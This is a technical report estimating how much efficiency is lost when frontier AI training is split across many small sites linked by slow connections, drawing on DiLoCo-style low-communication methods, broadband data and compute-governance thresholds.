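# The efficiency cost of splitting frontier AI training across many small sites

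## What a large training run needs, and what splitting it means

Frontier AI models are the largest and most capable of their time. A developer trains one by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialized chips, and normally keeps those chips in one place, where they exchange data over very fast links. A developer can also split the same computation across several sites, each with its own group of chips, connected by long-distance links. Some companies already split runs because one location cannot supply enough electricity. A developer might also split a run to avoid notice if a law or treaty restricted large training runs.

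Long-distance links carry less data than the links inside a data center, and signals take longer to cross them. A split run therefore needs more time, computation or equipment to produce a model as good as one trained at a single site. This excess, called the penalty, can be a few percent or severalfold, depending largely on the number of sites, their size and the speed of the links.

### One training step

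A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in layers. Training adjusts them in small steps. At each step, the chips run a batch of text, cut into word fragments called tokens, through the layers to predict each next token (the forward pass). A formula combines the errors in those predictions into a single score, the loss. The chips then work backward through the layers to calculate the gradient, a list of numbers that shows, for each weight, how a small change would raise or lower the loss. The training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next step starts from the new weights.

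A large run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million. That took about 235,000 updates, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI.

One chip would take far too long to process a batch of that size, so many chips share it. Suppose 1,000 chips each take a thousandth of the batch. Each chip calculates a gradient from its share, the system averages the 1,000 gradients, and every chip uses that average to update its copy of the weights. The average equals the gradient of the whole batch, so the updated weights are the same as if one chip had processed all of it.

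That equality holds only if all the chips started from the same weights. A gradient describes the slope of the loss at one setting of the weights and becomes less accurate as the weights move away from it. A chip that missed an update would compute its next gradient from different weights than the others, and the copies of the model would drift apart. Ordinary training avoids this by making every chip wait at the end of each step for the averaged gradient, so one slow link can hold up the whole run.

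### How much computation a run takes

The size of a run is its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that go into it. Austin and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, derive the standard estimate in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of their online textbook:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the forward pass takes 2 operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes 4, because at every layer the chips calculate both how the loss depends on that layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's input, which they need to continue to the previous layer. The total of 6 operations per weight per token gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At half their peak speed, about 18,800 of Google's TPU v5p chips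 would finish in 17 days, while sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would need roughly 25 years.

The rule leaves out attention, the part of the calculation that relates tokens to one another. By the textbook's estimate, attention dominates the calculation only for very long texts, above about 64,000 tokens in a large model. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, and for those models the rule counts only that fraction. The rule does not depend on location, so training a given model on a given amount of data takes the same number of operations at one site or at a thousand.

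### Data, tensor and pipeline parallelism

Developers divide a large model across chips, as well as the data, because the model is too big to train in one chip's memory. Training with Adam, a common method for turning gradients into weight updates, takes about 10 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 700 GB, while an H100 typically has 80 GB. The different ways of dividing the model and the data make very different demands on the links.

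Data parallelism is the arrangement described above: each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains on different data. The groups exchange gradients once per step, and the volume is large, since a gradient has as many entries as the model has weights. But the chips can send the gradients of the last layers while they are still calculating those of the earlier ones. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* gives the condition under which this hides the whole transfer:

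tokens per chip > chip speed ÷ link bandwidth

On a TPU v5p using its fast links along one axis of the chip grid, the links become the bottleneck below about 2,550 tokens per chip. Adding chips to a fixed batch eventually crosses that threshold, because each chip has less calculation to do while the amount to transfer stays the same.

Tensor parallelism splits weight matrices across several chips, so that each chip calculates part of the same layer. The chips have to combine their partial results at every layer, in both the forward and backward passes, before the next calculation can begin. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) describes this traffic as high in volume and blocking, which is why engineers give it the fastest links they have. Inside a standard server with eight H100s, each chip can exchange 900 GB per second with the others, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic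 AI* (2026), and 1,800 GB per second in the B200 generation. One exchange takes about 0.2 milliseconds per layer. Even within a server, tensor parallelism across eight chips runs 10 to 30 times slower without these links. An internet connection of 100 megabits per second carries 0.0125 GB per second, or 1/72,000 of the H100 figure.

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a consecutive block of layers. The first group processes its layers and passes the intermediate results to the next, and the gradients come back the other way. This needs the least bandwidth. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes how Microsoft and Nvidia trained a model with 530 billion parameters, keeping tensor parallelism inside single servers and running the pipeline between servers. The drawback is that later groups sit idle until the first results reach them. Cutting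 the batch into smaller pieces shortens the wait. In the simplest schedule, with P groups and M pieces, the ratio of idle time to working time is (P − 1)/M, so with four groups and 16 pieces it is 3/16, or about 19%.

Large runs combine several kinds of parallelism. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a setup with tensor parallelism innermost, pipeline parallelism further out and data parallelism outermost. Data parallelism moves more data than pipeline parallelism, but its traffic comes once per step and can overlap with computation. It therefore tolerates distance better, which is why most schemes for splitting a run between sites start from it.

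### Why a concentrated run is visible

Fast links work over short distances, so developers put the chips together in very large facilities. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 MW of power, as much as 250,000 households. It also found that the power needs of leading systems had doubled every year since 2019.

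A facility like that needs large buildings and a large grid connection or power plant, and nearly all the electricity it uses becomes heat that cooling equipment must remove. Outsiders can find such facilities without having the right to inspect them. Epoch AI uses satellite images, building permits and company disclosures, and as of September 2026 its *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Some of the remaining 56% may be at sites that are not hidden but that Epoch AI has not yet examined.

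Visibility matters because several rules depend on the size of a run. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 requires transparency and reporting from developers who train with more than 10²⁶. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, discusses a proposed treaty that would ban pre-training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require owners to register any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing speed of 16 H100 chips). A split run uses at least as many FLOP as a concentrated one, so it crosses the same legal thresholds, and splitting changes only how likely the authorities are to learn of it. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call dividing a run into smaller workloads to escape oversight "compute structuring". They think newer training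 methods make this much more feasible, but are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

### Three scales of splitting

Discussions of split training often group together cases that have little in common technically. Epoch AI uses "decentralized training" both for linked giant campuses and for volunteers pooling computers over the internet. Kryś and colleagues propose "distributed" for runs with one central coordinator and "decentralised" for community runs without one. That distinction concerns control, but the efficiency penalty depends more on the size of the sites and the speed of the links.

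| Scale | Approximate power per site | Links between sites |
|---|---|---|
| A few giant campuses, up to about two dozen | 300 MW to over 1,000 MW | Dedicated fiber |
| Tens of medium data centers | 3 to 50 MW | Varies widely |
| Hundreds or thousands of sites of about 16 H100-equivalents | About 24 kW | Ordinary internet |

At the largest scale, OpenAI and Google have already trained models across several data centers, though they have not published the distances. The most detailed public plan, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, is hypothetical. It describes a 10 GW run split over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare. A 4,800 km fiber network would connect the sites and carry 6 petabits per second between neighbors. The purpose of the split is to find enough electricity, and every site would be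 conspicuous.

The middle scale has no settled definition. Colossus's power draw works out to 1.5 kW per chip, including the equipment around it, and at that rate a data center with 2,000 to 30,000 chips draws 3 to 45 MW. Sites of this size can still hold a very large model on their own. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 TB of memory, which a model with around 128 billion parameters fills before the chips store any intermediate results, while 2,000 H100s have 160 TB.

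Rahman models the smallest sites, each with 16 H100-equivalents, a bandwidth of 100 megabits per second and a latency of 100 milliseconds. At the Colossus ratio, such a site would draw roughly 24 kW, about as much as 20 households. Older chips would draw more, since it takes 50 of Nvidia's earlier A100s to match 16 H100s. Splitting the training does not reduce the total power it needs, and a network of 2,880 such sites, one of the larger configurations in Rahman's model, would draw about 70 MW.

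The links in Epoch AI's plan have 60 million times the bandwidth of those in Rahman's model. Epoch AI's conclusion that splitting would lengthen a run by at most 5% therefore does not apply to small sites connected over the internet. Epoch AI also rules out ordinary internet connections for its method, which synchronizes the sites at every step.

### The penalty and its three forms

Part of the penalty is the share of time that chips sit idle while gradients or intermediate results cross a slow link. Epoch AI reports that INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet, ran for about 38 minutes between synchronizations and then spent 7 minutes on each one. The chips were therefore idle about 16% of the time.

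Splitting a run can also reduce how much the model improves with each operation. Developers can reduce the time chips spend waiting for data from other sites by letting each site train separately for many steps before averaging the results, as in DiLoCo, or by sending less precise gradients. The chips then stay busy, but the run needs more operations to reach the same loss. Epoch AI interprets published DiLoCo experiments as showing that going from one site to eight does as much harm as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. Measuring this inefficiency requires a comparison with a model trained at a single site, because measures of how busy the chips were don't include it.

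The remaining cost of splitting a training run is the money spent on extra equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the fiber and switches for the 23 campuses in its analysis would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. At small sites, the main extra expense is additional chips to make up for the other losses.

Published percentages often cannot be compared because they measure different things. Rahman reports that the chips in Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained over the internet, spent 94.5% of their time computing. In Rahman's own model, a network of 34 small sites has an efficiency of 0.37. The first figure reflects only time lost to waiting, and the second reflects only the reduced value of the computation. A network with both losses would get about 35% (0.945 × 0.37) of the value of an uninterrupted single-site run from each hour of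 chip time. "Utilization" can also mean the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into training, and 30 to 50% is a normal assumption for that share even at a single site.

Adding up the forms of loss risks counting the same loss twice. Rahman estimates that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP over 100-megabit links costs about three times as much as a centralized one. An efficiency of 0.37 already implies 2.7 times as many operations, so most of the threefold cost is the price of the chips that perform them.

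## How much data must pass between sites

When sites synchronize, they exchange an update that contains one number for every weight in the model. The transfer time is the size of that update divided by the bandwidth of the link. If the sites use ordinary internet connections and synchronize after every step, the transfers take hundreds of times longer than the calculations.

### A worked example

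In a hypothetical example, several sites with 16 H100 chips each train a model with 90 billion parameters. Each site holds a replica (a full copy of the model) and processes one million tokens per step. The arithmetic for this example is original to this report.

The model fits at each site with little room to spare. Training needs 900 GB of each site's 1,280 GB of memory at 10 bytes per parameter, which leaves 380 GB for intermediate results.

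The length of a step depends on how fast the chips work. Hardware figures from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, work out to a peak of about 990 trillion operations per second for one H100 using 16-bit numbers. In real runs, Epoch AI has recorded between 17 and 55% of the peak. At 40%, 16 chips perform 6.34 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The rule of 6 operations per weight per token then gives:

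6 × 90 billion × 1 million = 5.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per step

5.4 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (6.34 × 10¹⁵ per second) ≈ 85 seconds

The update has 90 billion entries of 16 bits each, or 1,440 gigabits (180 GB). If each site uploads its update, waits, and then downloads the average of all the updates, the chips work for the following share of the time:

| Bandwidth | One way | Upload, then download | Share of time chips work |
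|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbps | 4 hours | 8 hours | 0.3% |
| 1 Gbps | 24 minutes | 48 minutes | 3% |
| 25 Gbps | 58 seconds | 115 seconds | 43% |
| 400 Gbps | 4 seconds | 7 seconds | 92% |

The last row matches a single network port on the servers in Epoch AI's plan for linked campuses.

Sending part of the update while the chips are still calculating would help on the faster links. At 25 Gbps, it could raise the share of time the chips spend calculating from 43% to at most 74%. At 100 Mbps, the calculation could overlap with at most 85 seconds of the eight-hour transfer.

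Ten such sites would process 10 million tokens per step, so training on 1.8 trillion tokens would take 180,000 steps. The calculations alone would take 178 days, but with a synchronization over 100 Mbps links after every step, the run would take 165 years. It would use 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the 10²⁴ limit in the proposed treaty that Rahman discusses.

A smaller model would not raise the share of time the chips spend working, because the number of operations and the size of the update both grow in proportion to the number of weights. With 9 billion weights, a step would take 8.5 seconds and the two transfers 48 minutes, so the chips would still work 0.3% of the time. Faster chips would lower the share, since they would finish sooner and wait just as long. The share rises only if the link is faster, the update takes fewer bits per weight, or the site processes more tokens between transfers.

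The sites could also exchange data directly instead of going through a central server, using an all-reduce, an exchange that leaves every site with the combined result. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive the minimum traffic this needs. Suppose N sites each have their own value for one entry of the gradient. Adding up the values takes at least N − 1 messages, and the N − 1 sites that still lack the total then need one message each. That makes 2(N − 1) messages, or nearly two per site. With ten sites, each site receives 1.8 times the size of the update, and with 1,000 sites about twice. Direct exchange therefore saves little traffic compared with a central server, but the traffic at each site hardly grows as sites join.

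### Epoch AI's estimate of 5,000 years

Epoch AI made a similar calculation for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and was trained in 235,000 updates. It assumed a typical consumer upload speed of 60 Mbps and 32-bit gradients sent both ways at each update. Each exchange would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

One exchange takes 25 times as long as in the 90-billion-parameter example because the model is 7.5 times as large, each entry takes twice as many bits, and the link has only 60% of the bandwidth. With 16-bit gradients and 100 Mbps links, an exchange would still take 2.5 days and the run about 1,600 years. Both results include only transfer time, not computation.

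The estimate describes the simplest way to split a run, which nobody would use for a model this large over such links. Epoch AI also calculated that, at 60 Mbps and 32-bit precision, a model could have at most about 600 million parameters if each synchronization had to finish within ten minutes.

### Current broadband speeds

Most household connections download much faster than they upload, and a training site has to do both. The speed-testing website SpeedOf.Me reports worldwide medians of 33.9 Mbps for downloads and 19.9 Mbps for uploads. Its US medians for the first half of 2026 are 143.5 and 38.5 Mbps.

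Upload speeds depend heavily on the type of connection. Fiber uploads nearly as fast as it downloads. IEEE ComSoc's *Highlights from Ookla's U.S. Speedtest Connectivity Report* gives medians of 375 Mbps down and 321 Mbps up for AT&T Fiber. Fixed wireless, which connects a building through the mobile network, uploads much more slowly than it downloads. Winslow's *T-Mobile Continues to Dominate Ookla's Fixed Wireless Speed Tests* reports 222.7 Mbps down and 18.1 Mbps up. Broadband Breakfast's *Comcast Leads in Download Speed* (2026) gives typical speeds of 228 Mbps down and 46.9 Mbps up for Comcast, a cable company, and medians of 127 Mbps down and 21 Mbps up for Starlink, a satellite service.

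The last column of the table applies these speeds to the 180 GB update in the example.

| Connection | Download (Mbps) | Upload (Mbps) | Upload, then download |
|---|---|---|---|
| World median | 33.9 | 19.9 | 32 hours |
| T-Mobile fixed wireless | 222.7 | 18.1 | 24 hours |
| Starlink | 127 | 21 | 22 hours |
| US median | 143.5 | 38.5 | 13 hours |
| Comcast | 228 | 46.9 | 10 hours |
| AT&T Fiber | 375 | 321 | 2.3 hours |

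T-Mobile's service downloads faster than the US median but takes almost twice as long to synchronize, because the upload alone takes 22 hours. Cable companies are narrowing the gap between download and upload speeds. In markets where the cable brand Spectrum has upgraded most of its network, the median upload speed rose almost elevenfold in two years to 223.6 Mbps, according to Telecompaper's *Speedtest analysis highlights cable uplink progress in US and Canada*.

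These figures come from different testing companies and are only roughly comparable. SpeedOf.Me measures a single data stream, while Ookla typically opens several to a server inside the provider's own network, which gives higher results. ISPreview, a British broadband news site, points out that speed tests also depend on customers' Wi-Fi and choice of package. The results therefore reflect the speeds people use more than the speeds networks can carry. A developer willing to pay for business connections could get faster speeds.

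### When latency matters

Latency adds the same delay to a transfer whatever its size. In the example, a latency of 100 milliseconds adds a tenth of a second to a four-hour transfer. Rahman finds that latency has no significant effect on training over 100 Mbps links. Even if 1,000 sites passed data around a ring in 2,000 consecutive exchanges, the delays would total 200 seconds, less than 1% of the eight hours.

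Latency matters more on fast links, where sending the data takes little time. In an example from Epoch AI, a business connection of 10 Gbps with a latency of 100 milliseconds has one second to carry an update. Latency uses up a tenth of that second, and the rest is enough to send an update for a model with 560 million parameters at 16 bits each. Signals in fiber take about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so distance sets a minimum delay that more bandwidth cannot reduce.

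Latency also matters when chips communicate often. With data parallelism, chips wait for the network only about twice per step, but with tensor parallelism they wait several times per layer. A model with 100 layers and four exchanges per layer needs 400 exchanges for one forward and backward pass. At a latency of 10 microseconds per exchange, which is typical inside a server, the waits total 4 milliseconds, while at 100 milliseconds they total 40 seconds, not counting the time to send any data.

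### The limit inside a single data center

Even a single data center eventually loses efficiency as it grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a mathematical model of data movement to find how large a training run can be if it must finish in three months.

Their model relies on the Chinchilla rule that training makes the best use of computation at about 20 tokens per parameter. Doubling the number of parameters then doubles the number of tokens and quadruples the computation, so the developer needs four times as many chips to meet the same deadline. But the batch grows by only about a quarter in the model's main scenario. Each step therefore contains about 2.5 times as much work, divided among four times as many chips, so each chip does less work per step.

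Splitting a matrix multiplication into smaller pieces makes it less efficient, because the calculation in each piece shrinks faster than the data it must move. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows and columns takes about 2d³ operations and about 3d² reads and writes to memory, so halving d cuts the calculation to an eighth but the memory traffic only to a quarter. On an H100 using 8-bit numbers, memory becomes the bottleneck when d falls below about 900. The links between servers become a bottleneck at a larger size, when one server's piece of a weight matrix falls below about 26,000 on a side.

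For H100s, efficiency drops noticeably above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, where utilization (the share of peak speed a chip achieves) falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain on its own. The limit for the older A100 is slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the H100 improved on the A100's computing speed more than on its memory and network bandwidth.

A developer can go past this limit by buying more chips and accepting lower efficiency. Latency sets a harder one. Larger models need more steps, so each step has to be shorter, but every step has to pass through all the layers in order. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* expresses the limit as:

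parameters ≤ (training time × batch size) ÷ (80 × layers × latency)

The factor of 80 is 20 tokens per parameter times four delays per layer. In a three-month run with a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and 9 microseconds per delay, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters and takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. Adding chips would not raise this limit. Replacing the 9 microseconds with an internet latency of 100 milliseconds lowers it to 32 billion parameters and 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which rules out tensor parallelism between distant sites.

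Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say their formulas for both limits could be off by a factor of 10 to 100. They assume that chips never fail, which makes the results optimistic. The biggest uncertainty is how fast batches can grow. One published growth rate would raise the efficiency limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic. Epoch AI's later plan for 23 campuses is for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is above the efficiency limit of 2 × 10²⁸, but it assumes a batch of 1.1 billion tokens.

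The thresholds in current and proposed rules range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 200 times below the efficiency limit. A single well-equipped data center should lose little time to data movement in runs of that size, so when a run is split across sites, the split causes nearly all the time spent waiting for data.

### Why larger batches are not enough

Small sites could also use larger batches to do more work between transfers. In the 90-billion-parameter example, each site would have to process 338 million tokens per step before the calculations took as long as the transfers over a 100 Mbps link. Even then, the chips would be idle half the time unless the calculations and transfers overlapped.

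A batch that large would waste most of its data. More tokens make the gradient more accurate, but beyond the critical batch size the extra accuracy contributes little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

improvement per step = maximum improvement ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, a training step achieves half the maximum improvement. A batch ten times larger achieves 91% of the maximum, so ten times the computation per step yields only 1.8 times the progress.

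Epoch AI quotes an estimate by Zhang and colleagues (2024) of how the critical batch size grows with the amount of training data. For 1.8 trillion tokens, their formula gives a critical batch size of about 10 million tokens across all sites. Ten sites with one million tokens each would reach that figure, and a single site with 338 million would exceed it more than thirtyfold. To work for hours without wasting most of its data, a site has to update its own copy of the model between transfers, which causes the copies to drift apart.

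## Synchronizing less often

A site can spend less of its time waiting for transfers if it updates its own copy of the model for many training steps between them. In the 90-billion-parameter example, 50 steps take 71 minutes and one synchronization over 100 Mbps links takes eight hours. A site that synchronizes every 50 steps therefore trains about 13% of the time instead of 0.3%, and the whole run takes 3.8 years instead of 165. But the sites then have to combine copies that differ, without losing much of what each has gained.

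### Local SGD

The simplest way to combine the copies is to average their weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic method of training in small steps. In local SGD, each site takes H steps on its own data, the sites average their weights, and each continues from the average. With H = 1, this is the same as ordinary data parallelism. At the other extreme, the sites average only once, at the end of the run.

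Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, worked out how large H can be on convex problems, where the loss has the shape of a bowl with a single lowest point. On these problems, K sites make progress K times as fast as one site, just as they would if they synchronized at every step, provided that H stays below a limit proportional to:

√(T ÷ (K × b))

Here T is the number of steps and b is the batch size at each site. A run with four times as many steps can synchronize half as often, but one with four times as many sites has to synchronize twice as often. The proof depends on the copies staying close enough to their average that a gradient from one copy is nearly right for the average. The squared distance between the copies and their average grows at most in proportion to H².

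The loss of a language model is not convex, and for non-convex problems Stich cites a stricter limit, proportional to T^(1/4) ÷ K^(3/4). Both formulas show how the limit changes with the size of the run but not its numerical value, so developers have to find a workable H by experiment.

### The DiLoCo algorithm

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted this approach to language models at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "distributed low-communication" training. The sites begin with one shared set of weights and repeat the following round:

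1. Every site copies the shared weights.
2. Each site takes H training steps on its own data, using AdamW, a common variant of Adam.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the shared weights. The difference is its pseudo-gradient.
4. The sites average their pseudo-gradients, which is the only exchange of data in the round.
5. An outer update with Nesterov momentum applies the average to the shared weights.

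Momentum means that each update also includes a fading sum of the earlier ones. If θ is the shared weights, Δ the average pseudo-gradient and v the running sum, the outer update with the settings that Douillard and colleagues chose is:

v ← 0.9v + Δ

θ ← θ − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9v)

Without momentum, and with a multiplier of 1 instead of 0.7, the new shared weights would be the average of the sites' weights, as in local SGD. With momentum, movement in a direction that recurs every round builds up until each round moves the weights seven times the full pseudo-gradient in that direction. Movements that reverse from one round to the next largely cancel out.

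In the 2023 tests, plain averaging and an outer version of Adam both performed poorly, and Nesterov momentum performed best. Douillard and colleagues suggest that Nesterov momentum suits pseudo-gradients because each one covers hundreds of steps, though they did not test this. They also found that the outer update improved training with a single replica, where there is nothing to average. Some of DiLoCo's advantage over ordinary training may therefore come from the momentum, which a developer with one site could also use.

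AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. In DiLoCo, each site keeps its own averages. Sharing them would triple the data sent in each synchronization, which in the example would then take 24 hours instead of eight. When Douillard and colleagues tried sharing them, the model did not improve significantly.

### The first experiments

The 2023 experiments used models with 60 million, 150 million and 400 million parameters. In the main experiment, a 150-million-parameter model trained normally for 24,000 steps, then as eight replicas for another 64,000 steps with H = 500. The machines had 16 A100 chips each and were not necessarily in the same region.

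The results are in perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02. Ordinary training with the same data and computation reached 15.30 when it used a batch eight times larger, and 14.72 when it kept the normal batch and took eight times as many steps. A single replica, with an eighth of the computation, reached 16.23.

DiLoCo thus did better than large-batch training while synchronizing 500 times less often. The comparison may overstate its advantage, because Douillard and colleagues tuned the outer update but left the inner training settings unchanged, and a batch eight times larger usually needs a different learning rate (the size of each step). As they acknowledge, ordinary training with more steps got a better result from the same amount of computation, but it took eight times as long because the steps have to run one after another.

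Skipping the 24,000 steps of normal training raised the perplexity by only about 0.1. The largest of these models was over 200 times smaller than the 90-billion-parameter model in the example.

### Streaming DiLoCo

In the original method, the sites send the whole update at once and stop training until they receive the average. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to this method.

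The sites synchronize the model in fragments of three layers, one after another. With H = 100 and two fragments, for example, they synchronize the first at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. The total traffic stays the same, but a model with 24 layers, and so eight fragments, needs an eighth of the peak bandwidth.

The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged fragment arrives, each site blends it with its own current version, which preserves part of the work it did in the meantime. Delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. Douillard and colleagues recommend at most five, because longer delays saved little more time in their simulations.

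Finally, the sites send each number in the update with 4 bits, which did not measurably harm the model.

A simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model with H = 100 shows how much each change contributes:

| Method | Bandwidth needed for chips to work 90% of the time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 391 Gbps |
| DiLoCo | 23 Gbps |
| With fragments | 9.1 Gbps |
| With fragments and overlap | 4.3 Gbps |
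| With fragments, overlap and 4-bit updates | 1.1 Gbps |

The simulated sites finish a step in 4.9 seconds. The 16-chip sites in the 90-billion-parameter example take 85 seconds, so they could use links about 17 times slower for the same result.

Douillard and colleagues also trained real models with two replicas. With H = 100, a 1-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.66 after 25 billion tokens, against 2.67 for ordinary training, and both methods reached 2.45 after 250 billion. In the shorter run, the replicas exchanged 1.1 TB instead of 441 TB. Synchronizing less often reduced the traffic by a factor of 100, and using fewer bits per number reduced it by a further factor of 4. A 4-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.26, against 2.25 for ordinary training.

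A difference of 0.01 in loss corresponds to about 10% of the computation. This estimate comes from ordinary training in the same experiments, where going from 1 billion to 4 billion parameters lowered the loss from 2.49 to 2.25 and took 10.5 times the computation. Rounding results to two decimals can therefore hide a computation penalty of several percent.

DiLoCo also needs more memory. Besides the weights and the two AdamW averages, each site must store the last shared weights and the outer momentum, making five numbers per weight instead of three. In the example, the two additions would take 720 GB at 32 bits each, but the chips have only 380 GB to spare. With Streaming DiLoCo, a site can keep most of this extra data in ordinary server memory and load one fragment at a time. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 108 layers, that reduces the extra chip memory to about 20 GB, or 2%.

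### Overlapping a whole round

If the sites send the whole model at once over a slow link, a delay of five steps achieves little, because in the example five steps take seven minutes and the transfer takes eight hours. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports negligible gains from overlapping training with the transfer in this way at low bandwidth. In its tests of a 1.5-billion-parameter model without fragments, training also broke down, after about 900 steps with one group of settings and 500 with another. Sending the model in fragments may therefore be necessary for stability as well as for lower peaks.

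*Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (Kale, Douillard and Donchev, 2025) gives each transfer a full round of H steps to finish. In the simplest version, a site sends its pseudo-gradient, starts the next round without waiting, and applies the average when that round ends, by which time it is a full round out of date. With 500 million parameters, two replicas and H = 30, this raised the loss from 2.67 to 3.01. Cutting the outer learning rate to a quarter brought the loss down to 2.73.

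In their better version, called eager updates, each site combines its own latest pseudo-gradient with the other sites' pseudo-gradients from the previous round, so only the other sites' part is out of date. This gave a loss of 2.69. Allowing two rounds for each transfer raised it back to 2.73.

With eager updates, each site applies a slightly different update, so the copies never fully agree. The benefit also shrinks as sites join, because a site's own contribution is a smaller part of the average. Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *LACCO*, avoid both problems by keeping two sets of weights, A and B, and training from each in turn:

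1. The sites take H steps from A. Meanwhile, the average pseudo-gradient from the last round on B arrives, and the sites apply it to A to make a new B.
2. The sites take H steps from the new B. Meanwhile, the average from A arrives, and the sites update A with the mean of the two averages.

Every site applies the same updates, and no site has to wait if each transfer takes less time than H steps. The second set of weights and optimizer state takes extra memory, but most of that can be ordinary server memory.

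The table compares the losses for four replicas with H = 30:

| Method | 134 million parameters | 500 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 2.936 | 2.558 |
| DiLoCo, no overlap | 2.961 | 2.557 |
| LACCO | 2.988 | 2.561 |
| Eager updates | 3.020 | 2.576 |
| Simple delay | 3.117 | 2.675 |

With 16 replicas of the smaller model, eager updates fell far behind, at 3.445, while LACCO reached 3.154 and DiLoCo 3.143.

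Kopyshevskiy and colleagues also measured the time saved. With the 500-million-parameter model and 0.5 Gbps links, each round required 51.6 seconds of training and 49.4 seconds of transfer. DiLoCo took 101 seconds per round, and LACCO took 54 seconds. At 5 Gbps, the transfer took about 5 seconds, and LACCO was only 7% faster.

Full overlap can at most halve the duration of a round, because the round then lasts as long as the slower of the two activities instead of their sum. The gain is largest when training and transfer take equally long. In the 90-billion-parameter example, without compression, the chips would work for the following share of the time:

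| Local steps (H) | No overlap | Full overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13% | 15% |
| 100 | 23% | 30% |
| 340 | 50% | 100% |
| 500 | 60% | 100% |

At H = 50, overlapping communication with computation would shorten the run only from 3.8 years to 3.3. At H = 340, if the model still learned as much from each step, overlap would cut the run to 178 days, the time the computation alone takes.

### What more local steps cost

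Raising H reduces what the model learns from each step, because the replicas drift further apart before they combine their work. The clearest measurements come from *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), which kept the number of replicas at eight and tuned the settings separately for each H. A 178-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.950 at H = 30, 2.957 at 60, 2.976 at 120 and 3.008 at 240. Each doubling of H raised the loss by more than the previous one.

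The total increase in loss is 0.058. In the 2025 Streaming DiLoCo experiments, ordinary training of models with 100 to 300 million parameters needed about 1.5 times the computation to lower the loss by that much. The data and settings were different, so this is only a rough guide to the penalty.

Other experiments also varied H with a fixed number of replicas:

| Source and method | Parameters | Replicas | Change in H | Increase in loss |
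|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues, DiLoCo | 150 million | 8 | 50 to 1,000 | 0.03 |
| Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, DiLoCo | 134 million | 4 | 30 to 75 | 0.055 |
| Douillard and colleagues, Streaming DiLoCo | 1 billion | 2 | 30 to 100 | 0.02 |
| Douillard and colleagues, Streaming DiLoCo | 1 billion | 4 | 30 to 100 | 0.03 |
| Kale and colleagues, eager updates | 500 million | 2 | 30 to 500 | 0.05 |

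The results differ on how quickly the loss rises with H. The 2023 DiLoCo model's loss rose little even at H = 1,000, but the model had trained normally for 24,000 steps before the replicas separated, and its run was very long for its size. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues found a much steeper rise, but they kept all other settings the same as they changed H, so better tuning might have reduced it.

Synchronizing very often can also raise the loss. In experiments by Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, DiLoCo's loss was 3.034 at H = 5 but about 2.96 for H between 10 and 30. A pseudo-gradient that covers only a few steps is small and noisy, and an outer update designed for longer rounds works poorly with it.

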